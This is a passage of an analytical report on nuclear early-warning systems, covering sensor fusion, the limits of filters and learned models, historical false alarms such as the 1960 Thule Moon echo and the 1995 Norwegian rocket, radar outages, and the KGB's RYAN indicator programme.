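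Chinese specialists recognise the danger of false alarms. A 2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper used the incidents of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Other researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. Three experts proposed comparing several scans within a "prediction gate", the small area where a moving object should appear next, so that random noise is less likely to be mistaken for a missile. This technique can reduce a sensor's own false alarms, but it would not catch exercise data or a faulty chip later in the warning system.

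The claim that China lacks a two-sensor requirement is an inference from open literature. A government would normally keep its rules for nuclear use secret even if its engineers publish papers about algorithms, so the absence of published rules is weak evidence that none exist. Some fusion research may also be meant for missile defence, where tracking a missile quickly matters more than being certain that a nuclear attack has begun. Richter and Tom call the absence of the safeguard likely in their summary, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that high confidence is difficult and that fusion does not by itself rule the safeguard out. The literature gives more support to their concern about the possible effects of fused verdicts than to a conclusion about what Chinese officers require.

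### One assessment for each sensor type

A warning system can use fusion and still require separate confirmation. Richter and Tom call one way of doing this "dual algorithms". One program would assess only infrared data, and another only radar data. The infrared program could still merge raw readings from many satellites, which would help it detect dim missiles. A third program could combine all the data to estimate the number of missiles and where they were heading, but officers would treat its output only as advice. High confidence would require both the infrared and the radar assessments.

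The American system of 1980 had part of this arrangement. For submarine-launched missiles, the other command posts received direct sensor feeds as well as NORAD's combined picture, and their staff could see from the direct feeds that the reported attacks were false.

Keeping the assessments separate need not reduce sensitivity much. In the invented example, adding raw readings together detected 89% of dim missiles, and comparing separate verdicts detected 79%. If the program that adds the readings can alert officers but cannot confirm an attack, they still hear about the extra ten missiles in every hundred. They would have less confidence in those alerts, but reversible steps such as starting bomber engines could go ahead without confirmation.

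Two programs can still fail together. If both run on the same computer, one fault may corrupt both. If both receive the same simulated attack, both may classify it correctly and still raise a false alarm. Two learned models trained on the same flawed simulations could also make the same mistakes, and this connection is harder to notice. If the infrared program directs the radar to an area and the radar program then accepts a weaker signal there, the radar can find real missiles sooner, but its report is no longer independent. Engineers would need separate computers, separate training data and a record of every cue passed between the programs.

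Combining satellites and radar is also less useful against bombers and cruise missiles. Richter and Tom note that these give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, so satellites have difficulty detecting them. If only radar can follow a real attack, operators applying a strict two-sensor rule could not have high confidence in the warning until the weapons landed.

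## What do filters and learned models miss?

Running the infrared and radar assessments on separate programs protects a warning system against a fault in either program, but not against an event that nobody designed the system to recognise. Such an event can cause a false alarm or no alarm at all. NORAD has experienced both without AI being involved.

### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a set of giant radars facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. In 1957, the Air Force had required the designers to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history. Ray does not list the Moon among those causes.

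On 5 October the rising Moon triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD. The radar scanned two fan-shaped areas of sky, one above the other, and something appeared to cross the lower fan and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. A missile would have climbed from one to the other much faster. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same account and adds that Strategic Air Command also dismissed the alarm.

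The mistake came from how a radar measures distance, by timing the gap between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from a missile 4,800 kilometres away, at the edge of the Thule radar's range, returns in about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer pairs the late echo with a recent pulse, the Moon seems to be as close as a missile.

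Accounts differ on who realised the echoes came from the Moon. Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* credits an Air Force captain at Thule, who switched off the transmitter and saw the echoes stop. That would have ruled out a fault in the receiver, but echoes from real missiles would have stopped too, so he must have had another clue, perhaps the delay before they stopped. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits Brainerd Holmes, the engineer in charge of the project, who recognised the Moon from a description over the telephone. Stone and Banner also date the alarm to 6 September, but October is more likely, because both declassified histories give that date and the site was not officially in service in early September. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) repeats a claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9%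 certainty, but neither declassified history mentions the figure.

The designers probably overlooked the Moon because radars this powerful were so new. *DDRE BMD Assessment* (1961), a Pentagon review of missile defence, notes that a radar echo from the Moon had seemed remarkable only a few years earlier. But Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design the system, had used its prototype radar in pioneering experiments to detect the Moon and planets, so people on the project probably knew such echoes were possible. Nobody seems to have realised they could cause false alarms.

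The main contractor proposed a test that would have removed most of the alarms caused by the Moon. A member of the Lincoln Laboratory team then suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver was listening on a different frequency by the time the Moon's echo arrived. This removed all the Moon alarms. It hid almost nothing else, because a missile's echo nearly always returns before the frequency changes.

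Electrical interference from passing vehicles and test equipment caused more false alarms. Satellites and their debris then set off others until engineers installed another modification in July 1961. This correction was potentially riskier, because a rule that treats orbiting objects as harmless is safe only while nobody attacks from orbit. By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was testing a nuclear weapon designed to travel partway around the Earth in orbit. Ray does not explain how the modification identified satellites, so it is unclear whether it could have hidden such a weapon.

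### Slow objects over North America, 2023

In early February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed North America. General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, told reporters on 12 February that its air-surveillance radars use "velocity gates" to remove slow-moving clutter, which would otherwise put far more information on operators' screens. He said NORAD had adjusted some of these gates since the shootdown so that it could detect smaller objects (Department of Defense briefing transcript, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023).

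The old settings suited the threats NORAD expected. Lieutenant-General Pelletier of NORAD told Canada's defence committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the command had set up its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and had worked on detecting cruise missiles. Lowering the gate let the radars detect slower objects with weaker echoes, but also risked more false contacts from birds or windblown dust. Retired Canadian general Scott Clancy defended filtering in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects*, saying that radar data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever does not match the threats they expect.

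The extra detections led fighters to shoot down three more objects within days, over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. Air & Space Forces Magazine later described all three as likely harmless. The Lake Huron object took two days to deal with. On 11 February NORAD sent fighters and a tanker aircraft to find a radar contact over Montana, but the crews found nothing before dark and the radar operators lost the track. A contact that was probably the same object appeared near Wisconsin overnight, and NORAD sent more fighters, another tanker and a radar aircraft before one of the fighters destroyed it with a missile. Neither the US nor the Canadian government appears to have published the number of extra contacts, so outsiders cannot calculate how many false ones NORAD accepted for each object worth investigating.

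The new settings were also not the only reason for the increase, as VanHerck mentioned that operators were on heightened alert. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) says only that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the additional objects. President Biden confirmed in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response to Recent Aerial* (2023) that the purpose of the changes was "to pick up more slow-moving objects".

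It is less certain what the old settings had hidden. Four earlier Chinese balloons had approached or crossed the United States without NORAD detecting them at the time (Erickson, 2023, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*). VanHerck called this a "domain awareness gap" (Martinez and Seyler, 2023, *Chinese surveillance balloons during Trump, early Biden admin not spotted by NORAD*). NORAD learned about the flights later from US intelligence. The velocity gates are a plausible cause, but VanHerck did not say they were responsible, and NORAD detected the 2023 balloon before changing the settings.

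NORAD's commanders evidently thought the extra contacts were worth having. VanHerck's successor, General Gregory Guillot, told senators a year later that the adjusted sensitivity had given the command better awareness, according to Olay in *NORAD Commander*. But these radars watch for aircraft, not ballistic missiles, and NORAD can take a few days to investigate a balloon. Missile warning crews would have only minutes to assess any extra contacts from a looser filter.

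### Models that have never received data from an attack

A velocity gate is a number that an engineer can read and change, and NORAD adjusted its gates within days. A learned model can contain a similar rule that nobody wrote. If engineers labelled every slow object in the training data as clutter, the model will probably reject slow objects, but they could not see this by reading any single setting. To correct the model, they would need examples of what it had missed, and would then have to retrain and retest it.

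No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so engineers have no recordings of one to train a model on. They can use test launches, space launches and simulations, but an attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, unfamiliar flight paths, and sensors that fail as the first warheads land. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes the same shortage in a neighbouring field, the detection of secret nuclear weapons programmes. Researchers there have huge volumes of data but very few events of interest, and models often have to work in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Workshop participants were told that models built from data alone, without expert knowledge, would suffer "spectacular failures in the wild". Models have improved greatly since 2021, but improving a model does not produce data from a real attack.

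A simple invented model shows how it could be wrong and very confident at once. Suppose it uses only the time a heat source lasts. In the training data, missiles burn for 200 seconds on average and clutter lasts for 80 seconds. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and there are equal numbers of each. For a source lasting $x$ seconds, the probability that it is a missile is then

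$$P(\text{missile} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(x - 140)}}$$

The formula is exactly right for events like those in the training data. It also gives a score for every other event.

| Event | Duration | Score for "missile" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar missile | 200 seconds | Over 99.9% |
| Familiar clutter | 80 seconds | Under 0.1% |
| Unusually long fire | 500 seconds | Over 99.9% |
| New missile with a short burn | 100 seconds | 0.0006% |

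The fire gets a high score because 500 seconds is closer to the average for missiles than to the average for clutter, even though no missile the engineers recorded burned for nearly that long. Out-of-distribution detection, which measures how far a reading lies from all the training data, could catch this mistake, since the fire is 15 standard deviations from the average missile. The same check would not help with the new missile, whose burn time is only one standard deviation from the average for clutter. Real models use many measurements, and the new missile would probably differ from clutter in some of them, such as how it moves. But the check works only if an unfamiliar object differs from the training data in something the software measures.

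Scores can also mislead when the objects are familiar. A model is calibrated if its scores match the share of alerts that turn out to be real, and the invented model is calibrated only for data that are half missiles and half clutter. For that model, a score of 99% means the data are 99 times as likely to come from a missile as from clutter. But the satellites reportedly produce about 1,200 false tracks for every real launch, so the odds that such an alert is real are 99 to 1,200, or about 8%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the rate of real launches, but they cannot do so for a nuclear attack because nobody can measure its base rate.

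No nuclear-armed state appears to have published the miss rate or calibration of a learned model on missile-warning data. Northrop Grumman's claim about false tracks covers only the clutter removed, so it provides neither. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists poor training data and a mismatch between tool and task among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk.

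### What 300 test launches can show

A perfect score on 300 real launches, as in the parallel trial described earlier, still leaves room for a true miss rate of about 1%. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest miss rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time comes from

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01$$

This limit, at 95% confidence, holds only if the test launches are independent and resemble the launches the model will meet in service.

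Both conditions are doubtful. If the 300 launches involved only three types of missile, and the model either always detects a type or always misses it, the test effectively has a sample size of three. Even if those types were chosen at random from all missile types, the same calculation would only show that the model misses fewer than 63% of types. Testing more launches of the same three types would not lower that figure.

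Suppose also that a tenth of the missiles in a large attack belong to a type nobody tested, and that the model misses all of them. This would hardly matter, because the model would still detect nearly all the rest. But an attack that used only the untested type would produce no alert. Such an attack would probably be small, and small attacks are also the hardest for people to recognise.

The closest thing to a real test of this kind comes from the 1960s, when a warning network of radio transmitters and receivers on either side of the Soviet Union and China detected missiles by the disturbance they caused in the upper atmosphere. Wainstein and colleagues report that in 1966 and 1967 it detected 198 of 210 Soviet long-range missile tests, or 94%. Given the sample size, the true miss rate could be between about 3% and 10%. The network also detected all ten of the orbital weapons the Soviet Union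 tested in 1967, but with so few tests, its true miss rate for such weapons could still have been as high as a quarter. The twelve missed launches are presumably known only because another source recorded them. These were peacetime tests, mostly of single missiles, so even this record shows little about how the network would have performed in an attack.

An opponent can also change its missiles or their paths after the tests. Ray reports that the planners of the Arctic radars expected to detect 99% of a missile raid. That figure applied only to missiles that came over the Arctic on the expected paths. Wainstein and colleagues list several ways to avoid the radars, including low-angle flights and orbital weapons. Engineers found one such gap early and lowered the beam of one radar in Alaska to cover low-angle launches from a particular area.

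### When someone tries to deceive the sensors

An average miss rate is much less reassuring when an opponent is trying to deceive the model. If a model misses 1% of launches in tests, an opponent who knew which kinds it missed could use only those, and the model might miss nearly all of them. An opponent could also cause false alarms to wear down the crews or to make leaders distrust the system before a real attack. It could also mislead the software with fabricated intelligence, without interfering with the sensors.

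Wainstein and colleagues acknowledged that an enemy could deceive, blind or attack the Arctic radars. But they pointed out that commanders could treat any interference as a sign of attack, so the enemy would lose the advantage of surprise. A learned filter weakens this protection. If it discards the deceptive data as clutter, commanders may have no sign that anything is wrong.

However, the opponent would have to be extremely confident that a deception would work. Governments do not announce which launches their software detected, so the opponent cannot easily find out whether it works. If it failed, the victim would have both a warning of attack and evidence of hostile intent. Secrecy about the model and its training data therefore gives real protection, although a spy could remove that protection without anyone noticing.

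Defences against interference can also be slow and expensive. Ray writes that after tests in the summer of 1961, the US Air Defense Command asked for ten measures to protect the Arctic radars from jamming, which drowns out their signals. It expected them to cost more than $40 million. The defence secretary authorised $28 million in 1963, and engineers were not due to finish the work until 1966.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

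The most direct way to learn what a filter misses is for people to review a random sample of what it discards, but raw data feeds can be too large for this to catch rare errors. A contractor told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a single data feed for NORAD's Pathfinder software can produce 400 to 500 million records a day. If a filter wrongly discarded ten important records a day out of 400 million, analysts who checked 1,000 randomly chosen discarded records each day would find an important one about once in 110 years.

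Reviewing rejected tracks is more practical, because there are far fewer of them. Analysts could more often check those that scored closest to the threshold. They should still choose some at random, since the invented model scored the new missile at 0.0006%, far below any threshold a designer would choose. They could also check whether the filter had discarded launches known from other sources. All of this takes skilled people away from other work and finds errors only afterwards.

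Retaining the raw data lets engineers return to an event once they know what they missed. NORAD did this with data from 2015, when a man flew a small gyrocopter to the US Capitol and the sensors available that day failed to identify it. When NORAD later ran Pathfinder on the stored data, the software detected the gyrocopter, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander* (2021). But the engineers knew that the aircraft was there, and the article does not give the number of false detections in the same data. The test also involved a slow, low-flying aircraft, which has little in common with a ballistic missile.

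VanHerck told reporters in 2021 that about 98% of the data from NORAD's northern radars had previously gone unanalysed, according to Defense Daily. The Watch quotes him using the same figure for data that nobody shared, so it is unclear exactly what the figure measures. Either way, engineers can examine such data later if it is archived.

Storage may be cheap at some points in the system. The Defense Innovation Unit expects its planned fusion engine to handle a normal load of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, or about 10 to 16 terabytes a year, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. The raw sensor readings are probably much larger, and engineers would need them to recover a signal that an early filter had removed. A complete archive would also be valuable to a spy, because it would show what the sensors can and cannot detect.

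A model can also abstain by reporting that an event is unfamiliar instead of giving it a score. The officer then knows to examine the sensor data directly. If crews dealt with 6,000 tracks a month and the model abstained on 2% of them, crews would have about four extra tracks a day to examine. But in an attack with new missiles, the model might abstain on nearly every track at once, when the crew had the least time. Abstaining also wouldn't help with a new missile that looked like familiar clutter.

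Using several different models reduces errors that only one of them makes, but it helps much less with launches that are difficult for all of them. Suppose one launch in 20 is of an unfamiliar kind, and each of two models misses 1% of familiar launches and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Each model then misses about 5% overall. If their misses were independent across all launches, both would miss about one launch in 400. But even if their misses are independent only within each kind of launch, both will miss about one in 31, nearly all of them unfamiliar. If either model can raise an alert, false alerts may also almost double.

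The most useful second model may therefore be one that engineers did not train on examples. Borders and colleagues recommend building expert knowledge into AI where data are scarce. For missile warning, engineers could write a check of whether an object moves as gravity and air resistance require after its motors stop. The check would work for a missile that nobody had recorded, as long as it followed a ballistic path. A weapon that manoeuvred in flight would fail the check, so a failure would not be a safe reason to discard a track.

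## What happens when there are too few data?

A crew may have too few data because of a gap in coverage, reliance on one type of sensor, broken communications, or a notice that never reaches those on duty. Loosening a filter does not help in these cases, because the data were never collected or never delivered. The crew may also have no radar site to telephone, whereas an overloaded crew can set some tracks aside and call a site about the rest.

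### When a sensor goes quiet

When a working radar detects nothing, that is good evidence against an attack, but the lack of a detection from a radar that is out of service is no evidence either way. In the invented crisis from the first section, a satellite alarm is real half the time. The table shows how a radar with the same error rates as the satellite, but independent errors, would change that figure once a missile should have come into the radar's view.

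| State of the radar | Chance that the satellite alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Working, reports an attack | 99.99% |
| Working, reports nothing | 1% |
| Out of service since before the alarm | 50% |

Leaders who lose the radar therefore lose the observation that would probably have settled the alarm.

The last row assumes that the outage is unrelated to an attack, but an attacker might disable the radar first. Suppose half of attacks would begin that way, and that the radar otherwise breaks down in one hour out of 1,000. If the radar fails in the same hour as the satellite alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 50% to 99.8%. But if one false alarm in ten comes from a power or software failure that also disables the radar, the chance is only about 83%. The crew would therefore need to find out within minutes why the radar had stopped.

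Engineers can at least tell a quiet sensor from a dead one by making sensors send regular status messages. Communication links need safeguards too. Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how the system sends each warning over more than one route. A fast link carries ordinary traffic, and a slower link, built to survive longer under attack, carries the same message as a backup. The receiving centre deletes the duplicate, so that one event does not look like two. If the fast link fails, the warning still arrives, but later. Newer procedures may have replaced the instruction since.

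### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

That morning, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the project a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), but the Russian warning crew did not know about it. The Nuclear Museum says a bureaucratic error probably kept the message from both Russian officials and the radar crews.

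Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile off the Norwegian coast. Its altitude and distance travelled resembled those of a Trident II, which American submarines carry. The rocket flew north and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. But nobody can reliably predict where a missile will land while its motors are still firing, and this one had four stages. A single missile could also have been fired to blind Russia's radars at the start of a larger attack.

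The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal that connects a Russian president to the nuclear command system. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) attributes this to a former Russian diplomat, and reports that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake and stood down. The flight lasted about 20 minutes.

Accounts differ on how dangerous those minutes were. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Russia Matters questions that claim. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* says the world narrowly avoided nuclear war. The known facts better support the less alarming view. The activated briefcase shows that the warning reached Russia's leadership, but not that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch. Relations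 with the United States were fairly calm, and a single missile would have been an unlikely way to begin a war.

The danger also depends on whether Moscow would have fired before any warhead exploded. Blair wrote that the Soviet Union had prepared to do so. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagreed in a 2019 post on his website, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*. Even if Podvig is right, the same track would have been much harder to dismiss in a crisis, because the calm political situation was one of the best reasons to doubt it.

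### Gaps in Russia's warning network

Russia has sometimes had no warning satellites. Podvig reported in February 2015 that it had lost the last of its old ones, and it launched the first of a new type, Tundra, that November. In *Early warning*, his summary of the network, Podvig writes that four Tundra satellites can probably watch all likely launch areas continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take the planned ten.

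It is unclear how many of Russia's early-warning satellites still work. Podvig counted three in March 2025, in *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025). By December, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), he thought there might be only one, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections. Four days later, in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), he conceded that he might have "jumped the gun".

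The older satellites had to hold precise orbits because they looked for missiles against the background of space. Hendrickx writes in *EKS* that this viewing angle also exposed them to sunlight, which caused the false alarm of 1983. Tundra satellites apparently look down at the Earth and can drift further without losing their targets. Two other satellite trackers, Jonathan McDowell and Scott Tilley, found that four of the Tundra satellites had kept roughly to their stations. Tilley also noticed that all four had begun to shift west at about the same time, which suggested a planned manoeuvre. He picked up normal radio activity as well. Podvig found this fairly convincing but still doubted that the satellites were healthy. His summary lists all four as possibly working in January 2026.

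Podvig notes that Russia relies on satellites less than the United States does, so losing them need not cause alarm. But it would leave Russia more dependent on radars, which detect a missile minutes later than satellites do. It would also leave fewer ways to check a radar track like the one in 1995.

It is also unclear whether some of the radars are working. On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked the station at Armavir in southern Russia and appear to have damaged both of its radars, according to Podvig's *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026). In August 2026 he did not know whether they were working again. His general summary lists them as operational, but the August post is probably more reliable because it discusses the damage. A radar at Orsk was also reportedly attacked three days after the one at Armavir, but it is unclear whether it was damaged. At Olenegorsk, where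 officers tracked the Norwegian rocket, Podvig cannot tell whether the old radar still operates or whether its replacement has entered service.

### Radars damaged in the war with Iran

Iran has damaged American and allied warning radars since the war began on 28 February 2026. An Associated Press analysis, published in The Times of Israel as *Iran strikes on US Mideast bases first took out early-warning systems*, drew on satellite images and interviews with four regional officials to find that Iran at first concentrated on aircraft hangars and systems that detect incoming strikes. One radar in Jordan was reportedly destroyed. A much larger one in Qatar, apparently the only one of its kind in the region, was heavily damaged, and it is unclear whether it can be repaired. Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026), in *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, had counted at least ten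 attacks on radar sites by mid-March.

Most of these radars guide defences against regional missiles and do not watch for a nuclear attack on the United States. The Qatar radar is more relevant because it belongs to the same family as American early warning radars in the United States and Greenland, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. Such radars are large, fixed and fragile, and a small drone can disable one for a long time. TWZ warns that losing them raises fears about what defenders can no longer detect and leaves fewer ways to rule out a false track.

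It is harder to show that the damage made warning worse. Other sensors cover part of the gap, and a former NATO official told Beaule and colleagues that losing one of the smaller radars leaves a defender "partially blinded". TWZ could not confirm claims that damaged radars delayed alerts in Israel.

Iran also struck communications. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) lists satellite terminals among the targets. Early reports that a drone had hit a radar in Bahrain were probably wrong, because later images suggested that the dome it hit had covered a communications terminal. Losing a radar or a terminal could look the same to a distant command post, since no data would arrive in either case.

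### Seven minutes between India and Pakistan

A short flight can leave a crew with too few data even if every sensor works. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile over India at 6.43 p.m. and that the missile crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50. The missile had seemed to be heading for an Indian test range before it turned.

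Seven minutes is shorter than Marsh's longer estimate for radar confirmation alone. Pakistani officers had a real track moving towards them, and nobody in India had told them the launch was a mistake. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Its air force later dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

Pakistan did not retaliate, which is some evidence that a lone missile in peacetime gives leaders reason to wait. In May 2025, however, India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's air bases. An accidental launch during that fighting would have been much harder to recognise as an accident.

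The American instruction that Hayes analysed accepts more false reports for missiles fired within a region than for those on longer flights, in exchange for speed, a policy called "assured" warning. This makes sense when troops respond by taking cover or firing interceptors. India and Pakistan have only regional flight times, but a missile between them could be nuclear. Accepting more false reports there would be far more dangerous if leaders used the same reports to decide on retaliation.

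### What software can recover

AI can help when a sensor has recorded a signal too weak to notice. Adding successive images from one sensor, like adding readings from two sensors, makes a dim missile stand out from the noise. If the missile raises each reading by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, adding 16 images raises the missile's total to 16 but the noise's standard deviation only to 4. Because the missile moves, the software has to try many possible paths to find the right points to add, and each extra path is another chance for noise to resemble a missile. A learned model might narrow the search. The method still needs time to collect 16 images, and it can't recover data that a destroyed radar never recorded.

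Software can also estimate where a missile went while no sensor could follow it. Once the motors stop, gravity largely determines the path, so ordinary physics is enough to estimate it over a short gap. If the measured speed is wrong by 50 metres per second, the estimated position will be about 15 kilometres off after five minutes. A learned model could compare the missile with known types to estimate how much longer its motors will burn, but a new type or a manoeuvre would make the estimate wrong.

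An estimate is not a second observation, however good it is. Suppose a radar is out of service and software uses the satellite's data to draw the track that the radar would have shown. If the satellite is wrong, the track will be wrong too. In the crisis example, the chance that the alarm is real is still only 50%, but an officer who mistook the estimated track for a radar report would think it was 99.99%. Dual phenomenology therefore requires that displays clearly mark estimated tracks and that fusion software not count them as reports.

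### Notices, hotlines and shared data

Sometimes the missing information is another country's explanation, which no analysis of sensor data can supply. The 1995 and 2022 incidents show which remedies might have helped.

| Remedy | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Indian missile, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notification | Would probably have explained the track, had it reached the crew | No help, since nobody planned the launch |
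| Hotline | Could have brought an explanation during the flight | Useful if India had called within a few minutes |
| Shared satellite data | Could have shown one launch from a research site | Little help, since cruise missiles give off little heat |
| AI estimate of the path | Might have shown sooner that Russia was not the target | Unreliable, since the missile could turn |

Notifying other countries of missile launches takes few resources, and software could make the practice more dependable by matching each new track against announced launches. An attacker could announce a test as cover, so the software should use a notice to account only for the number of missiles announced, at the stated time and place. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to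 this agreement while suspending New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The 1988 agreement is separate from New START, so it did not lapse when the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia and China have a similar arrangement, which they extended for ten years in 2020. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles.

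A hotline can deal with accidents if someone uses it in time. Indian and Pakistani military commanders have one and used it to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. India apparently did not use it to warn Pakistan in 2022. A caller can lie, so a call is weaker evidence than a radar report, but immediately admitting an accident would at least give the other side a reason to wait.

Shared warning data would add real observations. Around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would mishandle the date, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together in Colorado. That June, the two governments agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Shared data would be most valuable to a country with few working satellites. However, the recipient would have to trust that its rival had not altered or withheld anything, and the sender would reveal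 something about what its sensors can detect.

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states begin by sharing their warning procedures. That would be easier than sharing live data and could help each state understand how the others would handle a false alarm. But it might also show an attacker which checks to defeat.

Additional sensors can provide more data without relying on a rival's honesty. TWZ argues that Iran's attacks strengthen the case for tracking missiles from space, where drones cannot reach the sensors. Satellites that follow a missile after its motors stop could replace some of the coverage lost when a radar is lost. But if they track the missile by heat, they would be a less independent check than radar on the infrared satellites that detected the launch.

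## Can intelligence data show that an attack is being prepared?

Strategic warning affects how credible a sensor alarm is, because an alarm that is almost certainly false in peacetime may well be real in a crisis. Strategic warning may also arrive days or weeks before a launch, which leaves time to check it. But preparations for an attack look much like preparations to defend against one, and no intelligence service has ever watched a country prepare a nuclear missile attack.

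### How indicators add up

Intelligence services often rely on indicators, which are observable steps that a country would probably take before attacking. For example, mobile missiles might leave their bases, or crews might load nuclear weapons onto aircraft. Analysts list the indicators in advance and assign people or sensors to look for each one. They then judge from the pattern of reports whether an attack has become more likely.

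Take an invented list of 20 indicators. Each has a 60% chance of appearing in a month when a country is preparing an attack and a 20% chance in any other month, and they appear independently. Each sign that appears therefore triples the odds of an attack, and each sign that fails to appear halves them. In an ordinary month about four signs appear and 16 do not. An analyst who hears only about the four will multiply the odds by 81. An analyst who counts all 20 will multiply them by

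$$3^4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} \approx \frac{1}{800}$$

The same month of intelligence can look alarming to one analyst and reassuring to another. In peacetime, most of the evidence is in reports that collectors found nothing, which they have little reason to send.

The signs are also unlikely to be independent. A large exercise can empty missile bases and fill command posts at the same time, so several signs may have one cause and should count as roughly one piece of evidence. If the exercise rehearses an attack, they may be barely any evidence of a real one, because a realistic rehearsal produces the same signs.

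### The KGB's model of Soviet weakness

In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence ran a huge indicator programme called RYAN, or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The name covered both a computer model and a worldwide effort to collect signs of an attack. Much of the public detail comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the US president, which became public in 2015.

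The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s. According to the Board, it held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept them up to date. The designers reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against that score.

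| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB would say it could not guarantee the country's security |

The model measured relative national strength, not whether missiles were being readied. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. A score of 45 was therefore evidence of Soviet economic and military decline, but the leadership received it as a measure of danger. The Board suspected that the numbers impressed Soviet leaders partly because nearly all the leaders had trained as engineers. But *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes the East German foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, warning that Soviet computer projects might never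 work in practice.

According to one account in the Board's review, the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. However, the Board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

### What Moscow asked for and what officers sent

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. He ordered a special institute to draw up collection requirements by November, although the institute had asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the requirements were badly designed because they were rushed.

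Several of the requirements were sensible. Officers were to watch the aircraft from which a president could direct a war, and the staff who would manage a crisis in Washington. Other requirements covered signs that could have meant almost anything. The Board lists movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. The London office had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Increased activity in any of these areas might precede a war, but ordinary commerce would also produce it, so seeing it would barely change the odds that an attack was being prepared.

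In February 1983 Moscow told its offices in NATO countries that an attack could follow seven to ten days after a preliminary decision to launch it. It also demanded a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. This rule should have produced the negative reports that the calculation above requires. The London officers who handled the reports did not believe that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but the office still sent alarming material to satisfy the demand. Moscow read it as confirmation and asked for more, in what the Board called a "self-reinforcing cycle".

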